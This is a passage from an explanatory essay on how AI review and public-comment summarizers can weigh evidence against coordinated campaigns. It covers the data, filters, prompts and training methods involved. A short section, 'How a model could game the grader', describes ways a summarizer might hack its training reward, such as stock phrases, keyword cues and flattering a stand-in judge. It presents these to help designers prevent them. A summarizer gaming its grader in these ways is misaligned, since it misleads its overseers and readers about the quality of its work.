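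The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. Six days later it relabelled the total as the number of submissions, including unpublished ones. Marcum and Haddad worked out the dates by comparing archived copies of the site's code. They don't know whether their test prompted the change. The old totals are still there, so the correction applies only to new comments:

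| Proposed regulation | Comments received, according to the site | Comments posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Numbers typed into the form |
| Wilderness on public land | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the researchers' own test |
| Maintenance of one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Numbers typed into the form |
| Definition of protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | One posted copy for each mass letter |

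The Airbus proposal is a technical order, which usually attracts a handful of comments. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that someone inflated its total, but they can't think of another explanation. They found it in a random sample of 300 proposals. Most of the totals in the sample closely matched the number of posted comments, so inflation on this scale seems to have been rare.

For the grants proposal, some of the missing 332,000 could be genuine signatures on attached petitions. OMB may also have held back some comments, which would put the true total a little above the posted one. But even 164,000 is a very large number of comments. Marcum and Paine analysed 62,432 rulemaking files and found that very few attracted 100,000 or more. Reporters were right that the proposal had provoked an unusual response, although their number was about three times too high.

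### What the grant comments can show

Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* counted 94% against and 6% in favour among the about 51,000 comments posted by 9 July. The Washington Post used AI to classify a similar number, with reporters checking a sample, and found at least 88% against, according to NASA Watch's *Let’s Destroy American Science* (2026).

Tech Policy Press also looked for form letters, which made up about 16% of the comments. They accounted for nearly nine in ten supportive comments but only one in eight opposing ones. Removing them all would therefore raise the opposition from 94% to about 99%, but it would also exclude some 2,500 supporters, who may well be real people. An honest summary could report the totals with and without form letters in a single sentence.

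These percentages don't describe the American public, because scientific societies had urged their members to comment, and some had built tools to make it easier. The totals show that the people most affected by grants were alarmed and willing to act, which is useful for a politician to know, but they don't show whether the change would damage research.

Even an accurate percentage can become inaccurate as people repeat it. Kovac applied the 94% to "almost 300,000 comments already sent", but Tech Policy Press had read only the 51,000 that the site had posted. Nobody outside the government could have read the rest, and many of them probably didn't exist.

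The protected waters proposal raises the opposite problem. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) posts one representative letter in place of thousands of identical ones, and the file contains 47 such representative letters. If mass letters explain the whole gap between comments received and comments posted, each posted letter stands for an average of about 2,500 people. A program that summarized only the posted texts could treat a letter with thousands of signers as one person's comment and badly understate how many people share its view.

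### Fake opposition to an Ohio solar farm

In some decisions, officials treat public support as a reason in itself, which makes faking it more worthwhile. Ohio's Power Siting Board, which licenses power plants, has to decide whether a project serves the public interest. In recent years it has repeatedly denied solar farms because local governments or residents opposed them.

One of these was Crossroads Solar, a $98 million project in Morrow County. Doug Herling, a vice president of the developer, reviewed the comments and found at least 34 from people who had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county. All 34 opposed the project. For *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (Canary Media, 2026), Kathiann Kowalski looked up every name in voter records and a telephone directory. She found only one of them in the town given, and an email to that person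 bounced.

One of the comments read "REAL PEOPLE THAT LIVE HERE DO NOT WANT THE SOLAR SCAM!" A model given only this text can't detect that its author couldn't be found. Missing records don't prove that a person is fake, since not everyone registers to vote or has a listed number, but 33 failed searches out of 34 would be very unlikely if the commenters were all real.

Herling then discarded the apparently false, anonymous and duplicate comments. More than 78% of the remaining commenters supported the project. Support was 58% among those from Morrow County and 44% among those from the three townships where the panels would stand. Herling works for the developer, and discarding anonymous comments may have excluded some honest opponents who feared a quarrel with their neighbours. Still, his results contradict a local opposition group's claim that residents opposed the project ten to one, a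 figure that didn't hold up under cross-examination.

The three percentages also show that a clean count doesn't determine whose preferences should matter. Neighbours would have to live beside the panels, while people across the state would use the electricity. A summary that reported only the 78% would mislead the board as much as one that reported only the 44%.

The board denied the permit in March 2026. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged the suspicious comments but found substantial opposition without them. It relied heavily on resolutions by local governments, including one that a township passed two to one after a trustee changed his mind. The fake comments may therefore not have changed the outcome. Herling testified that exaggerated claims about local opinion had helped persuade those governments to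 object, which is plausible but hard to prove.

Opponents also warned of fires, contaminated drinking water and stray voltage. Engineers could assess these factual claims, but according to Kowalski the board didn't examine whether they were true. Heidi Gorovitz Robertson, a law professor at Cleveland State University, argued that regulators should check whether each concern has a factual basis and whether the developer's plans already deal with it. One documented case of contaminated water near a similar solar farm should worry the board more than a hundred comments that only mention contamination.

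Ohio's regulators have since done little to stop fake comments, according to a later Canary Media article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

### When agencies use AI to read comments

Agencies have long paid contractors to read and summarize large numbers of comments, according to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Some agencies have started to use AI, which does the same work far faster. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) carries two examples from a Bloomberg report by Stephen Lee. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment.

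Both tools produce something that the law doesn't require. Knowing that 94% of commenters oppose a proposal doesn't tell an agency which arguments it has to answer. If one commenter in 164,000 points out that the agency's cost estimate counts the same savings twice, a sentiment tool would record only one more "oppose". An opponent could then cite the unanswered comment in court. The contributor with the hot plug has no such remedy against a shop, so an agency has a much stronger incentive than Amazon to notice a single evidenced claim.

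The other legal risk is that the Administrative Procedure Act requires reasoned decision-making, but people generally can't trace how a language model reached its output. An analysis in the Yale Journal on Regulation compares this with agencies' existing duty to justify their mathematical models. An agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the language model, how it checked the results, and why it considers them reliable. Simply approving the output of a tool known to make mistakes would be unlawful.

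These duties don't rule out AI summaries. An agency could have a model list every distinct argument with links to the comments behind it, then have staff check a sample of the comments the model set aside. That would be much easier to defend than a sentiment score, and probably better than the work of contractors tired from reading a hundred thousand comments. But Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports that panelists warned that using AI to cut regulations could expose agencies to greater legal risk, and courts haven't settled how much human reading the law requires.

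A model that looks for strong arguments can also be biased. Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulations*, gave Claude the comments on a Department of Transportation proposal about refunds for delayed baggage. Some of its policy recommendations leaned towards the views of industry commenters, which the department's final rule had not adopted. Raso judged Claude better suited to summarizing comments than to recommending policy. The model is now old, and the department's decision isn't necessarily right. But airlines can afford lawyers and economists, and passengers usually can't. If a summarizer rewards polished analysis, weighting by evidence could favour whoever can pay for that analysis. A passenger's dated baggage receipt is also evidence, and it may show how long the bag took better than an industry estimate does.

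### Shoppers and officials need different numbers

A shopper wants to know what will probably happen if they buy a charger. Unlike genuine buyers' experiences, bought reviews don't help with that, so a summarizer should ideally leave them out of the count.

An official drafting a regulation mainly needs to learn about facts and consequences that the agency has overlooked. A large number of comments can show that people care, and sometimes who they are, but adds little to any particular argument. Marcum and Paine worry that large totals hide the few comments with information that could improve a regulation. This is the same problem as in the charger example, but on a larger scale, and it is becoming more common. Agencies published an average of 46,000 comments a year on regulations.gov from 2000 to 2007, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference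 of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies should process comments.

The official also shouldn't delete organised comments the way a shop would delete bought reviews, because real people who sign a shared letter still have preferences. The exception is comments filed under invented or borrowed identities. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments on net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally), and Marcum and Paine attribute most of them to a bot farm.

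Telling these cases apart takes information that the texts don't contain. Amazon could notice from its records that 120 customers with little else in common all bought and praised the same charger in one week. It can't easily see a refund that the seller sends through another payment service. An agency typically knows less about its commenters, because people can give any name they like. But it knows what it received and did not publish, including how many copies of a letter arrived. In Ohio, the developer, who had money at stake, and one reporter did most of the checking.

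A summarizer that gets only the published texts lacks this information, so it may overcount or undercount the people behind them. It may report 120 Amazon reviews that one seller paid for as 120 satisfied customers, or report a letter in the EPA's file as a single objection when thousands of people signed it. The company or agency that supplies the texts could prevent both errors by including the number of people behind them, which it already has or could at least estimate.

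## Building and training summarizers to weigh evidence

A company building a summarizer can change the model's input, how the pipeline combines reviews, the instructions, the training, and the format of the summary. Most published methods try to keep copies of a claim from adding weight. Far fewer try to give documented claims more weight than undocumented ones, though a summarizer needs to do both.

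### Showing the model one report per group

If copied text sways a model, a pipeline can remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues built such a filter for news. It compares each report with earlier ones, groups the reports that seem to copy one another, and passes on only the earliest report in each group.

The filter uses two tests. The first looks for shared runs of five words, which fails when a language model has reworded the text. The second therefore looks for new details. A rewrite usually keeps the names, numbers, dates and quotations of the original, while a reporter who covered the event separately usually adds some. The novelty of a later report is

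$$N = \frac{\text{details in the later report that the earlier one lacks}}{\text{all details in the later report}}$$

and the filter treats anything below 0.4 as a copy. Suppose one charger review mentions a 65-watt rating, a MacBook, a £20 price and a purchase in March. A reworded version keeps the rating, the MacBook and the price and adds a trip to Leeds. One of its four details is new, so its novelty is 0.25 and it counts as a copy. Another buyer mentions the same rating, a Pixel phone, two weeks of use and Heathrow, which gives 0.75.

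On whole news articles, the novelty test caught 91% of the rewrites by the model phi4, and 74% when phi4 was told to invent extra details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had reworked from a shared source, because journalists tend to add names and figures of their own.

Metales and colleagues then inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real articles and had two small models judge each claim, first from all the reports and then from one report per group:

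| Share of claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies agreed between two sources that don't copy each other | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

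The result for reprints somewhat overstates how well the filter works, because the same software had picked out those groups of reprints. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. With the filter, phi4's acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points, but Llama 3.2's fell by about 10, because repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones.

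The filter did not work against sources that agreed on a lie and wrote it up separately. This is a bigger problem for shops than for newspapers. A seller who refunds 120 buyers in return for praise can let each write their own review, and Zhai and Ching found that fake reviews on Amazon resemble one another only slightly more than genuine five-star reviews do. A shop would need its records of accounts, purchases and posting times to group the fake reviews.

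Short reviews are also difficult for the filter. A report with no names, numbers or quotations has a novelty of zero by definition, so the filter treats it as a copy. Such reports are rare in news, but a review like "great charger, fast delivery" has none of these details, and the filter could merge dozens of honest buyers' reviews into one. A version for reviews should probably leave such texts unmerged unless the platform's records connect them.

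Even with good groups, accepting any claim that two groups make is a poor substitute for a model's judgment. Metales and colleagues tried this rule on the same articles, and it accepted 99% of the lies from colluding sources but only half of the true claims. It missed the other half because it rejects any claim that has a single source, so the report of the hot plug would never pass. Removing copies makes a count more accurate, but counting still works against a claim that only one source makes.

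### Keeping what each copy adds

Passing on only the earliest report can throw away evidence, such as the photograph of a lorry that one resident added to the shared letter about the bypass.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) proposes merging each group into a single record that keeps every distinct passage and drops only the repeats. It also defines groups separately for each claim, since two texts can share a source on one point and not on another. All 120 letters form one group for the traffic forecast, but the lines that resident added about the lorry count as a separate source.

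Liu and colleagues tested how much the boundaries between groups matter by keeping the words fixed and changing only how they divided them into records. Four small models had to choose between two answers to a disputed question. Splitting 160 words from one source into four records raised the probability of the answer those words supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Merging 160 words from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. Wrongly merging honest buyers into one source can therefore do about as much damage as failing to merge the members of a coordinated campaign.

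A single record doesn't make every group equally influential, though. Keeping all 160 words of one source instead of 40 gained 3 to 30 points. A campaign could exploit this by spreading many different claims across its copies, since the merged record would keep them all. Liu and colleagues also tested fictional products, using four promotional texts that restated the same three facts in different styles. In this test, the effect of regrouping varied between models and sometimes reversed, so a shop should test its own model before relying on the method.

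Some pipelines shrink their input by sampling, which can preserve a campaign's majority. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* describes methods that choose a small sample with the same shares of each sentiment and topic as the full set. In the simplest method, a topic's quota is its share of the reviews times the sample size, rounded to a whole number. In a sample of 20 charger reviews, the campaign's praise would keep about 60% of the places. If overheating were a separate topic, its quota of 0.1 would round to zero, so the algorithm could never choose the hot plug report.

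### Counting or merging opinions before writing

Other methods add a step between reading the reviews and writing the summary. *REFER* prompts the model to first work out how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, then write "a balanced summary that accurately reflects the frequency of these opinions." The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people often reason better about "30 out of 100" than about "a 30% chance".

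The researchers tested the prompt on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. Their measures compare each view's share of the summary with its share of the input, so a perfect score means the two shares match exactly. The prompt helped most when they combined it with an instruction to think step by step or to be fair. It worked poorly with the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, which skipped the counting in one example. The summaries were fairest when the researchers supplied the true counts.

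If its counts were accurate, such a summary of the charger reviews would represent the campaign in full. The report of the hot plug would count as one more negative review alongside the complaints about the short cable, and the thermometer reading would not affect the count.

Belief merging, the method in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, takes the decision away from the language model. A model first turns each review into a list of aspects with a positive or negative opinion on each. For films, the aspects include plot, script and pacing. A separate program then considers every possible overall description of the film, such as "good plot, weak script, slow pacing", and measures how far each one is from each reviewer's list. If $K_i$ is the list from reviewer $i$ and $d$ counts the aspects on which a description $\omega$ disagrees with it, the usual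 total is

$$D(\omega) = \sum_i d(\omega, K_i).$$

The program picks the description with the smallest total, averages any ties, and gives the result to a language model to put into prose.

Merging the reviewers' opinions before the model wrote the summary made small models much more dependable in a test on 914 films with about 94 reviews each. A judge model rated summaries from 0 to 10 for how well they covered the reviewers' opinions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.5 when it had to combine the reviews itself and 6.9 when it only had to write up the merged opinions. GPT-5 scored about 7 in both cases.

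With this total, merging gives the same result as majority voting, although the paper presents it as an alternative. Each aspect adds its own disagreements to the sum, so the program can settle each aspect separately, and the majority's view always produces fewer disagreements. If the 120 near-identical reviews call the charger safe and one reviewer says it overheats, "safe" produces one disagreement and "overheats" produces 120, so the program chooses "safe".

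The general framework allows other ways of combining the distances, such as minimising the distance to the reviewer who disagrees most. Each description then leaves some reviewer at a distance of 1, so the two tie and one reviewer counts as much as 120. This would keep the hot plug report from being outvoted, but it would do the same for an invented complaint with no evidence.

*REFER* aims to give each opinion its fair share of the summary, and belief merging aims to find a fair compromise between reviewers. Both approaches are reasonable for matters of taste, but neither records the evidence behind a reviewer's claim, such as a thermometer reading.

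Belief merging could account for evidence by weighting each reviewer's disagreement by the strength of their evidence. A natural weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios. With the invented figures from the earlier table, the hot plug report adds ln 25, or 3.2, in favor of a fault. The 79 silent buyers count 0.7 against one, and the rarity of faulty chargers counts another 4.6 against. The total is −2.1, which corresponds to the 11% chance of a fault found earlier.

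But a program that has to choose one description would still choose "no fault", because the charger is probably fine. That would discard the 11% chance of a fault, which justifies a warning. The step before writing should therefore pass on a probability for each important factual claim instead of a verdict.

### Telling the model to count each source once

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. In each of 2,976 artificial problems, two sources each gave three reports on a yes-or-no question, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. Within a source, the reports' errors could be independent, fully shared, or partly shared. The prompt included all these figures, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that a perfect reasoner would give.

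Suppose all six reports agree on "yes" and the question starts at even odds. If the reports err independently, each one multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, making "yes" 97.6% likely. Counting each source once, as the instruction requires, uses only two reports and gives 77.5%. That figure is exactly right only if each source's reports are pure copies that share all their errors, in which case 97.6% is too high.

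The researchers measured error as the average squared gap between a model's probability and the exact one. The instruction changed it as follows, with positive numbers meaning that answers got worse:

| Model | Reports from one source err independently | Reports from one source share all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.030 | −0.030 |
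| GPT-6 Luna | −0.014 | −0.003 (could be chance) |

Opus and Sol were already within 0.001 of the exact probability in nearly every problem without the instruction, so it could hardly improve their answers. When given the instruction, they followed the rule perfectly, and their answers became as inaccurate as the rule itself.

Haiku normally gave agreeing reports too much weight. When a source's three reports were effectively one, Haiku treated them as worth 2.9. The rule corrected this, but it made Haiku give too little weight to reports that carried separate information. Luna hardly used the reports and often just repeated the starting probability. It also rarely followed the rule. In 415 problems with independent errors, the rule's answer differed from the starting probability, and Luna matched the rule's answer in only one of them. The instruction still moved Luna's answers in the right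 direction on average.

Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which told the model that a copy adds nothing, that different reports from one source may each add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note raised none of the four models' errors by more than 0.0002. But it helped less where help was most needed, cutting Haiku's error on fully shared reports by only 0.003. The gentler note is clearly the safer choice for a strong model.

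The rule would also improve with a small change, which is to take the majority of each source's reports instead of the earliest one. When reports are independent, this reduces the rule's error from 0.045 to 0.019. It also prevents a source's first report from alone determining how that source is counted, which matters when an organiser can choose which review to post first.

A review summarizer has a harder task than the models in this test because its input doesn't state how closely the errors are related. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures with verbal descriptions, Opus came within 0.001 of the exact answer in only 319 of 998 problems, down from all 998. The small models that Metales and colleagues tested ignored notes about shared sources. Before using such an instruction, a shop should test its own model with and without it on products whose faults are known, for instance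 from past recalls. This needn't be expensive, as the whole test of four models cost about $99.

### Training a model to ignore copies

Training can build the desired behaviour into the model. *Whose Facts Win?* uses a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The teacher is the original model, which stays unchanged. The student starts as a copy of it and learns to answer as the teacher would if nothing had been repeated.

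Each training example is a pair of prompts. The first, $C_U$, contains two conflicting tables of facts, each with a named source. The second, $C_R$, is the same except that one table appears twice. The student is trained to reduce

$$L = \lambda\, D\big(f_t(C_U)\,\|\,f_s(C_U)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D\big(f_t(C_U)\,\|\,f_s(C_R)\big),$$

where $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the teacher's and student's answer probabilities. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers unchanged. The second makes its answers to the repeated version match the teacher's answers to the unrepeated one. With $\lambda$ set to 0.2, the second term counts four times as much.

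Suppose the teacher gives the government's date a probability of 60%. The student also gives it 60% normally, but only 30% when the rival table appears twice. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.19, or about 0.15. Training lowers the second term by moving the 30% back towards 60%.

Schuster and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-3-4B, using 1,500 pairs about 12 invented entities. They then tested the model on 361 other entities and on kinds of source not used in training. Its shift towards a repeated, unsourced table fell from 45.9 to 9.6 percentage points, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government source over no source. These figures come from the trained model with a credibility prompt, so training alone doesn't account for all of the improvement.

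The method treats the teacher's answer to the unrepeated prompt as correct, so if that answer relies on impossible statistics, the student will learn to rely on them too. The training also contains no examples in which new evidence should change the answer. A student could therefore do well by giving less weight to any text that resembles earlier text, including the account of a second witness who happens to use similar words.

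Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models on both requirements. Their examples come in matched families. One version has a single observation, another adds reports that merely pass it on, a third adds a new observation, and a fourth adds the new observation after the relayed reports. The prompts state which reports are relays. The training objective has four parts:

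$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 4L_{\text{inv}} + 2L_{\text{update}} + L_{\text{order}}$$

The first part rewards probabilities close to the exact answer. The second penalises any change when a report adds no evidence. The third requires new evidence to shift the answer by the right amount, whether or not relays came before it. The fourth penalises changes that depend only on the order of the reports.

Huang and colleagues compared the full objective with training on its first part alone, using two models with about 4 billion parameters. After eight relays of the same observation, Qwen3-4B's odds typically moved by a factor of 2.75 with the simpler training and 1.09 with the full objective. The error in its response to new evidence fell by 41%. The other model, Phi-4-mini, improved by similar amounts. The full objective also used 13 versions of each example instead of seven, so some of the gain may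 come from the extra data.

A model could resist relays simply by giving less weight to every report. To check for this, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of reports with the same author and result, one a relay and the other a new observation. On a scale where 0 means treating both the same and 1 means the correct difference, Qwen3-4B scored 0.03 after the simpler training and 0.78 after the full training. It had learned to tell the two apart, at least when the prompt identified which was which. This training doesn't address how to work that out from a page of reviews.

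### A proposed training set for summaries

These methods train models to choose an answer or give a probability, but a summarizer has to write a paragraph. The following proposal, which nobody has tested, extends them to summaries.

Each example would start from a set of reviews about a real product, with the platform's records of accounts, purchases and posting times. The designers would then make one change at a time and specify how the summary should respond. For the charger, the pairs might include these:

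| Change to the reviews | What should happen to the summary |
|---|---|
| Add 120 copies or rewordings of one review, with records that connect them | The factual claims stay the same |
| Put the reviews in a different order | Nothing changes |
| Remove the photographs and thermometer reading but keep the complaint | The warning becomes weaker |
| Add a report of a hot plug from an unconnected buyer | The warning becomes stronger and mentions two buyers |
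| Add that another charger also overheated in the same socket | The summary mentions the socket, and the charger looks less suspect |
| Change the reading to 400°C beside an undamaged plastic plug | The warning becomes weaker |
| Add 50 real buyers who dislike the colour | Only the account of people's tastes changes |

The records have to be part of the input, because a model can't distinguish 120 good rewordings from 120 separate buyers by the text alone. Without the records, training on such pairs would only teach the model to guess from style. Some examples should leave the records out, and the target summaries for those examples shouldn't state how many independent people agree.

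The designers wouldn't need to write a perfect summary for each set of reviews. A grader could score the difference between two summaries instead. Let $B(x)$ again be readers' estimate of the chance of a fault, this time from the summary of review set $x$. The penalty for a pair of changes could be

$$L = \big|B(x_{\text{copies}}) - B(x)\big| + \max\big(0,\; m - [B(x_{\text{evidence}}) - B(x)]\big),$$

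where $m$ is the smallest acceptable rise when someone adds good evidence. Suppose the original summary leaves readers at 11%. If adding copies brings them down to 4%, the first term is 0.07. A second, unconnected report of a hot plug without proof should raise the estimate to about 44%, using the earlier figures. With $m$ at 0.2, a summary that raises it only to 15% incurs a further penalty of 0.16. Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with good scores more likely, could then use the total as a negative reward.

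This penalty doesn't discourage excessive alarm, so the grader also needs to check the wording. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) contains a useful rubric for judging how an AI agent combined sources that agree. The rubric covers overclaims, such as dropping the conditions under which the sources support a claim, and underclaims, such as adding needless doubt to a well-evidenced fact. "This charger overheats" would be an overclaim. "One customer may have noticed some warmth" would be an underclaim if the customer had measured a dangerous temperature.

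The grader would also check that the reviews support each sentence, that the numbers of people are right, and that opinions about colour or price appear in fair proportion, because a summary that handled the warning perfectly would still be useless if everything else in it were invented.

### How a model could game the grader

A summarizer could satisfy the first half of the penalty by always writing "opinions vary." The pairs with added evidence prevent this, because that sentence would leave readers' estimates unchanged. A summarizer could also earn points by repeating every warning it finds, so the set needs false warnings about sound products, as does the experiment proposed earlier.

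Superficial clues are harder to deal with. If the documented reports in the training set usually mention a thermometer, the model may learn to give weight to the word "thermometer". The impossible reading and the bad socket are meant to break that link, but designers can't anticipate every form of fake rigour. Similarly, if one language model wrote all the rewordings, the summarizer might learn to discount reviews in that model's style, including those from honest buyers who had used it to tidy up their writing. The designers should use several rewriting models and keep at least one out of training for the final test.

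A model could use the records as another shortcut and learn to ignore every review in a connected group, including the one from the resident with the photograph of the lorry. Some groups should therefore include a member who adds her own evidence.

The reader is probably the weakest part of this design. Asking people to estimate the risk after each of a million training summaries is impractical, so a language model would have to stand in for them. But that model may have a repetition bias too. The summarizer could learn to mention a warning twice, or to call it "verified", because those words change the stand-in's estimate more than they should. The DeliberationJudge paper reports that general-purpose models matched people's ratings poorly, so the designers would need to compare the stand-in with human readers regularly, using summaries from late in training, when the summarizer would have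 had time to learn any tricks.

A model that passed every test could still be fooled by a rival who buys the charger, fakes convincing photographs and leaves no suspicious records.

### Separate lines for separate questions

A single paragraph makes a count of opinions compete for space with a warning. A summary could instead have one line for what most people say, one for what someone reports with evidence, and one for signs of coordination:

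> Most reviewers praise the fast charging and good value, though some find the cable short. One buyer reports a dangerously hot plug, with dated photos and a thermometer reading. None of the 79 other reviewers mentions heat. This summary does not count 120 near-identical reviews from one week.

This is just under 300 characters, so it would fit even within Apple's limit. The compact size and solid build are no longer in the first line because the 79 unconnected buyers in the example don't write about them.

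Each line answers a different question, so the pipeline can use a different method for each. Frequency weighting suits the first line once the pipeline has grouped the reviews, and *REFER* or belief merging could help write it. The second line needs the probability and potential harm of each reported problem. The third depends mostly on the platform's records. Separate lines also make mistakes easier to find, because nobody can excuse leaving a documented fault out of the second line as a fair reflection of what most customers think.

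The platform should print "Reported with evidence" only after confirming that the attachments exist. If there is nothing to report, leaving the line out would be better than printing "no problems reported", which many readers would take as an assurance of safety.

The third line should describe what the platform observed without calling the reviews fake, since honest buyers may have borrowed the same phrases. A rival could also post 120 clumsy rave reviews to make a seller look dishonest, so the platform should check purchase records before displaying the line.

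In a public consultation, the first line would still count every resident who signed a shared letter. The second would give the letter's traffic forecast once, with any evidence the letter includes, and the third would note the shared text.

Reserving a line for serious reports also carries risks. A rival who fakes one convincing report would get a third of the summary, and a pipeline that has to fill the line may promote the most alarming of several weak complaints. The line should therefore appear only when a report passes the threshold for its potential harm, and it should link to the original review so that readers can examine the photographs.

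## The argument for weighing evidence, premise by premise

A summary needs a separate line for documented reports only if such reports deserve more room than their numbers would earn. The argument that they do has five steps:

1. Readers use these summaries to decide what to buy, where to stay or what policy to make.
2. For factual questions, what helps them is the weight of the evidence, not the number of voices.
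3. Coordinated agreement adds little evidence.
4. A summarizer can recognise evidence and coordination well enough to act on them.
5. So it should give a well-evidenced lone claim more prominence than its frequency warrants.

### What readers want from a summary

Summaries almost certainly affect decisions. In the UC San Diego experiment, a summary that reversed a reviewer's verdict made people much more willing to buy. It is less clear how many readers rely on a summary without checking it. NCLC (2026), an American consumer law group, disputes a study that found few users fact-check AI output. The study tracked only 11 of the 24 steps that the company behind it associates with safe use, and it couldn't detect checks that people made outside the conversation. Tripadvisor also points out that travellers can click through to the reviews.

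But checking the reviews does much less to correct omissions. A shopper who reads "fast charging" in a summary can look for the reviews behind it, but has no reason to search 200 reviews for a hot plug if the summary never mentions heat.

A stronger objection to the second step is that some readers do want to know what people think. A manufacturer choosing next year's colour wants a count, and so does a councillor who asks how many residents oppose a bypass. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for its models, draws a similar distinction, asking for evidence from reliable sources on whether the Earth is flat and for respect for individual tastes on anchovy ice cream. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, recommends that models explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgments, so that they can be fair about values without treating every factual claim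 as equally good. The objection doesn't refute the second step, which applies only to factual questions, but the step doesn't cover how to summarize the rest of the reviews.

Amazon calls its summary section "Customers say", which a reader could fairly take as a promise to report common opinions. A paragraph that gave a third of its space to one customer's claim, without saying that only one customer made it, would break that promise. Attributing the claim mostly solves this, because "one buyer reports a hot plug" still tells the reader what a customer says.

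The second step also contrasts the weight of evidence too sharply with the number of sources, since the number of sources is itself evidence when they are independent.

### Does the summarizer have to spot the campaign?

The third step is the best supported of the five. The main exception is people who checked a claim before repeating it.

The fourth step is the weakest. Impossible statistics can sway models, filters miss reworded campaigns, and a rival can fabricate a convincing report. But part of the conclusion doesn't depend on detecting coordination. Under the invented figures used earlier, the charger has an 11% chance of being faulty if the 120 reviews carry no information, and about a 4% chance if they come from genuine buyers. Both are above the 2% threshold for mentioning the report.

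Detection starts to matter when false warnings cost more. That threshold set £49 of avoidable harm against a £1 cost for a false warning, which covers only the reader's loss. Suppose, pessimistically, that a warning drives away every reader and that each lost sale would have earned the seller £4. A false warning then costs £5 per reader, and the threshold rises to 5/54, or about 9%. Now the report belongs in the summary if the 120 are a campaign and not if they are genuine. (This is harsh on the warning, since some other seller usually gains the lost sale.)

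To compare the two kinds of error, imagine 1,000 charger models, each with one such report, an 11% chance of a fault and 1,000 readers:

| | Cost of mentioning every report | Cost of omitting every report |
|---|---|---|
| 110 faulty models | None | £5.39 million in avoidable harm |
| 890 sound models | £4.45 million in false alarms | None |

Mentioning the reports costs less overall, but honest sellers bear most of the cost of false alarms. Each of the 890 loses £4,000 and gets nothing in return. That is a good reason to let sellers reply beside the warning, and to remove the warning promptly if a test clears the product. If the avoidable harm averaged only £10, it would be better to leave the reports out, because omitting them would cost £1.1 million, less than mentioning them would.

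The harm from mistakes about citizens is harder to measure. If a system wrongly concludes that 120 residents are a campaign and deletes their comments, they lose their say in a decision about their own town. The harm is much smaller if the system discounts only their shared traffic forecast and still counts all 120 as opponents of the bypass, because a mistake then makes that forecast look less well supported than it is.

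### Mention it, give it equal prominence or adopt it

"More prominence than its frequency warrants" could mean at least three things for the hot plug. The summarizer could mention the report in an attributed sentence. It could give both sides equal prominence, as in "some buyers consider the charger safe, while others report overheating". Or it could state as fact that "this charger overheats".

These wordings would lead shoppers to different decisions. If a buyer of a defective design again loses £50 on average, an 11% chance of a defect means an expected loss of £5.50. A shopper who can get an equally good charger for the same price should switch, while a shopper whose only alternative costs £20 more should not. A sentence that conveys a modest, unconfirmed risk lets both choose sensibly.

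Omitting the report would mislead the first shopper, and giving it equal prominence would mislead the second by suggesting a roughly even chance of a defect. At those odds, the expected loss would be £25 and the more expensive charger would look worth buying. Stating the claim as fact would have the same effect, and the claim would probably be false.

More evidence can justify a stronger wording. With the likelihood ratios from the earlier table, further reports would change the estimate quickly:

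| Reports of a hot plug, alongside the 79 silent buyers | Chance of a fault | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The documented report | 11% | Mention it |
| The documented report and one unproven report | 44% | Give the two sides roughly equal prominence |
| The documented report and three unproven reports | 97% | Come close to stating it as fact |

All of this assumes that the reviewers are unconnected. A rival with four accounts could produce the reviews in the last row in an afternoon, so a platform should check its records before it treats the fault as established. A recall notice or a laboratory test would be a much safer basis for adopting the claim.

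The argument therefore strongly supports mentioning a well-evidenced report of serious harm. It supports giving it equal prominence only when the evidence is fairly evenly balanced, and reviews alone will rarely justify adopting the report's claim.
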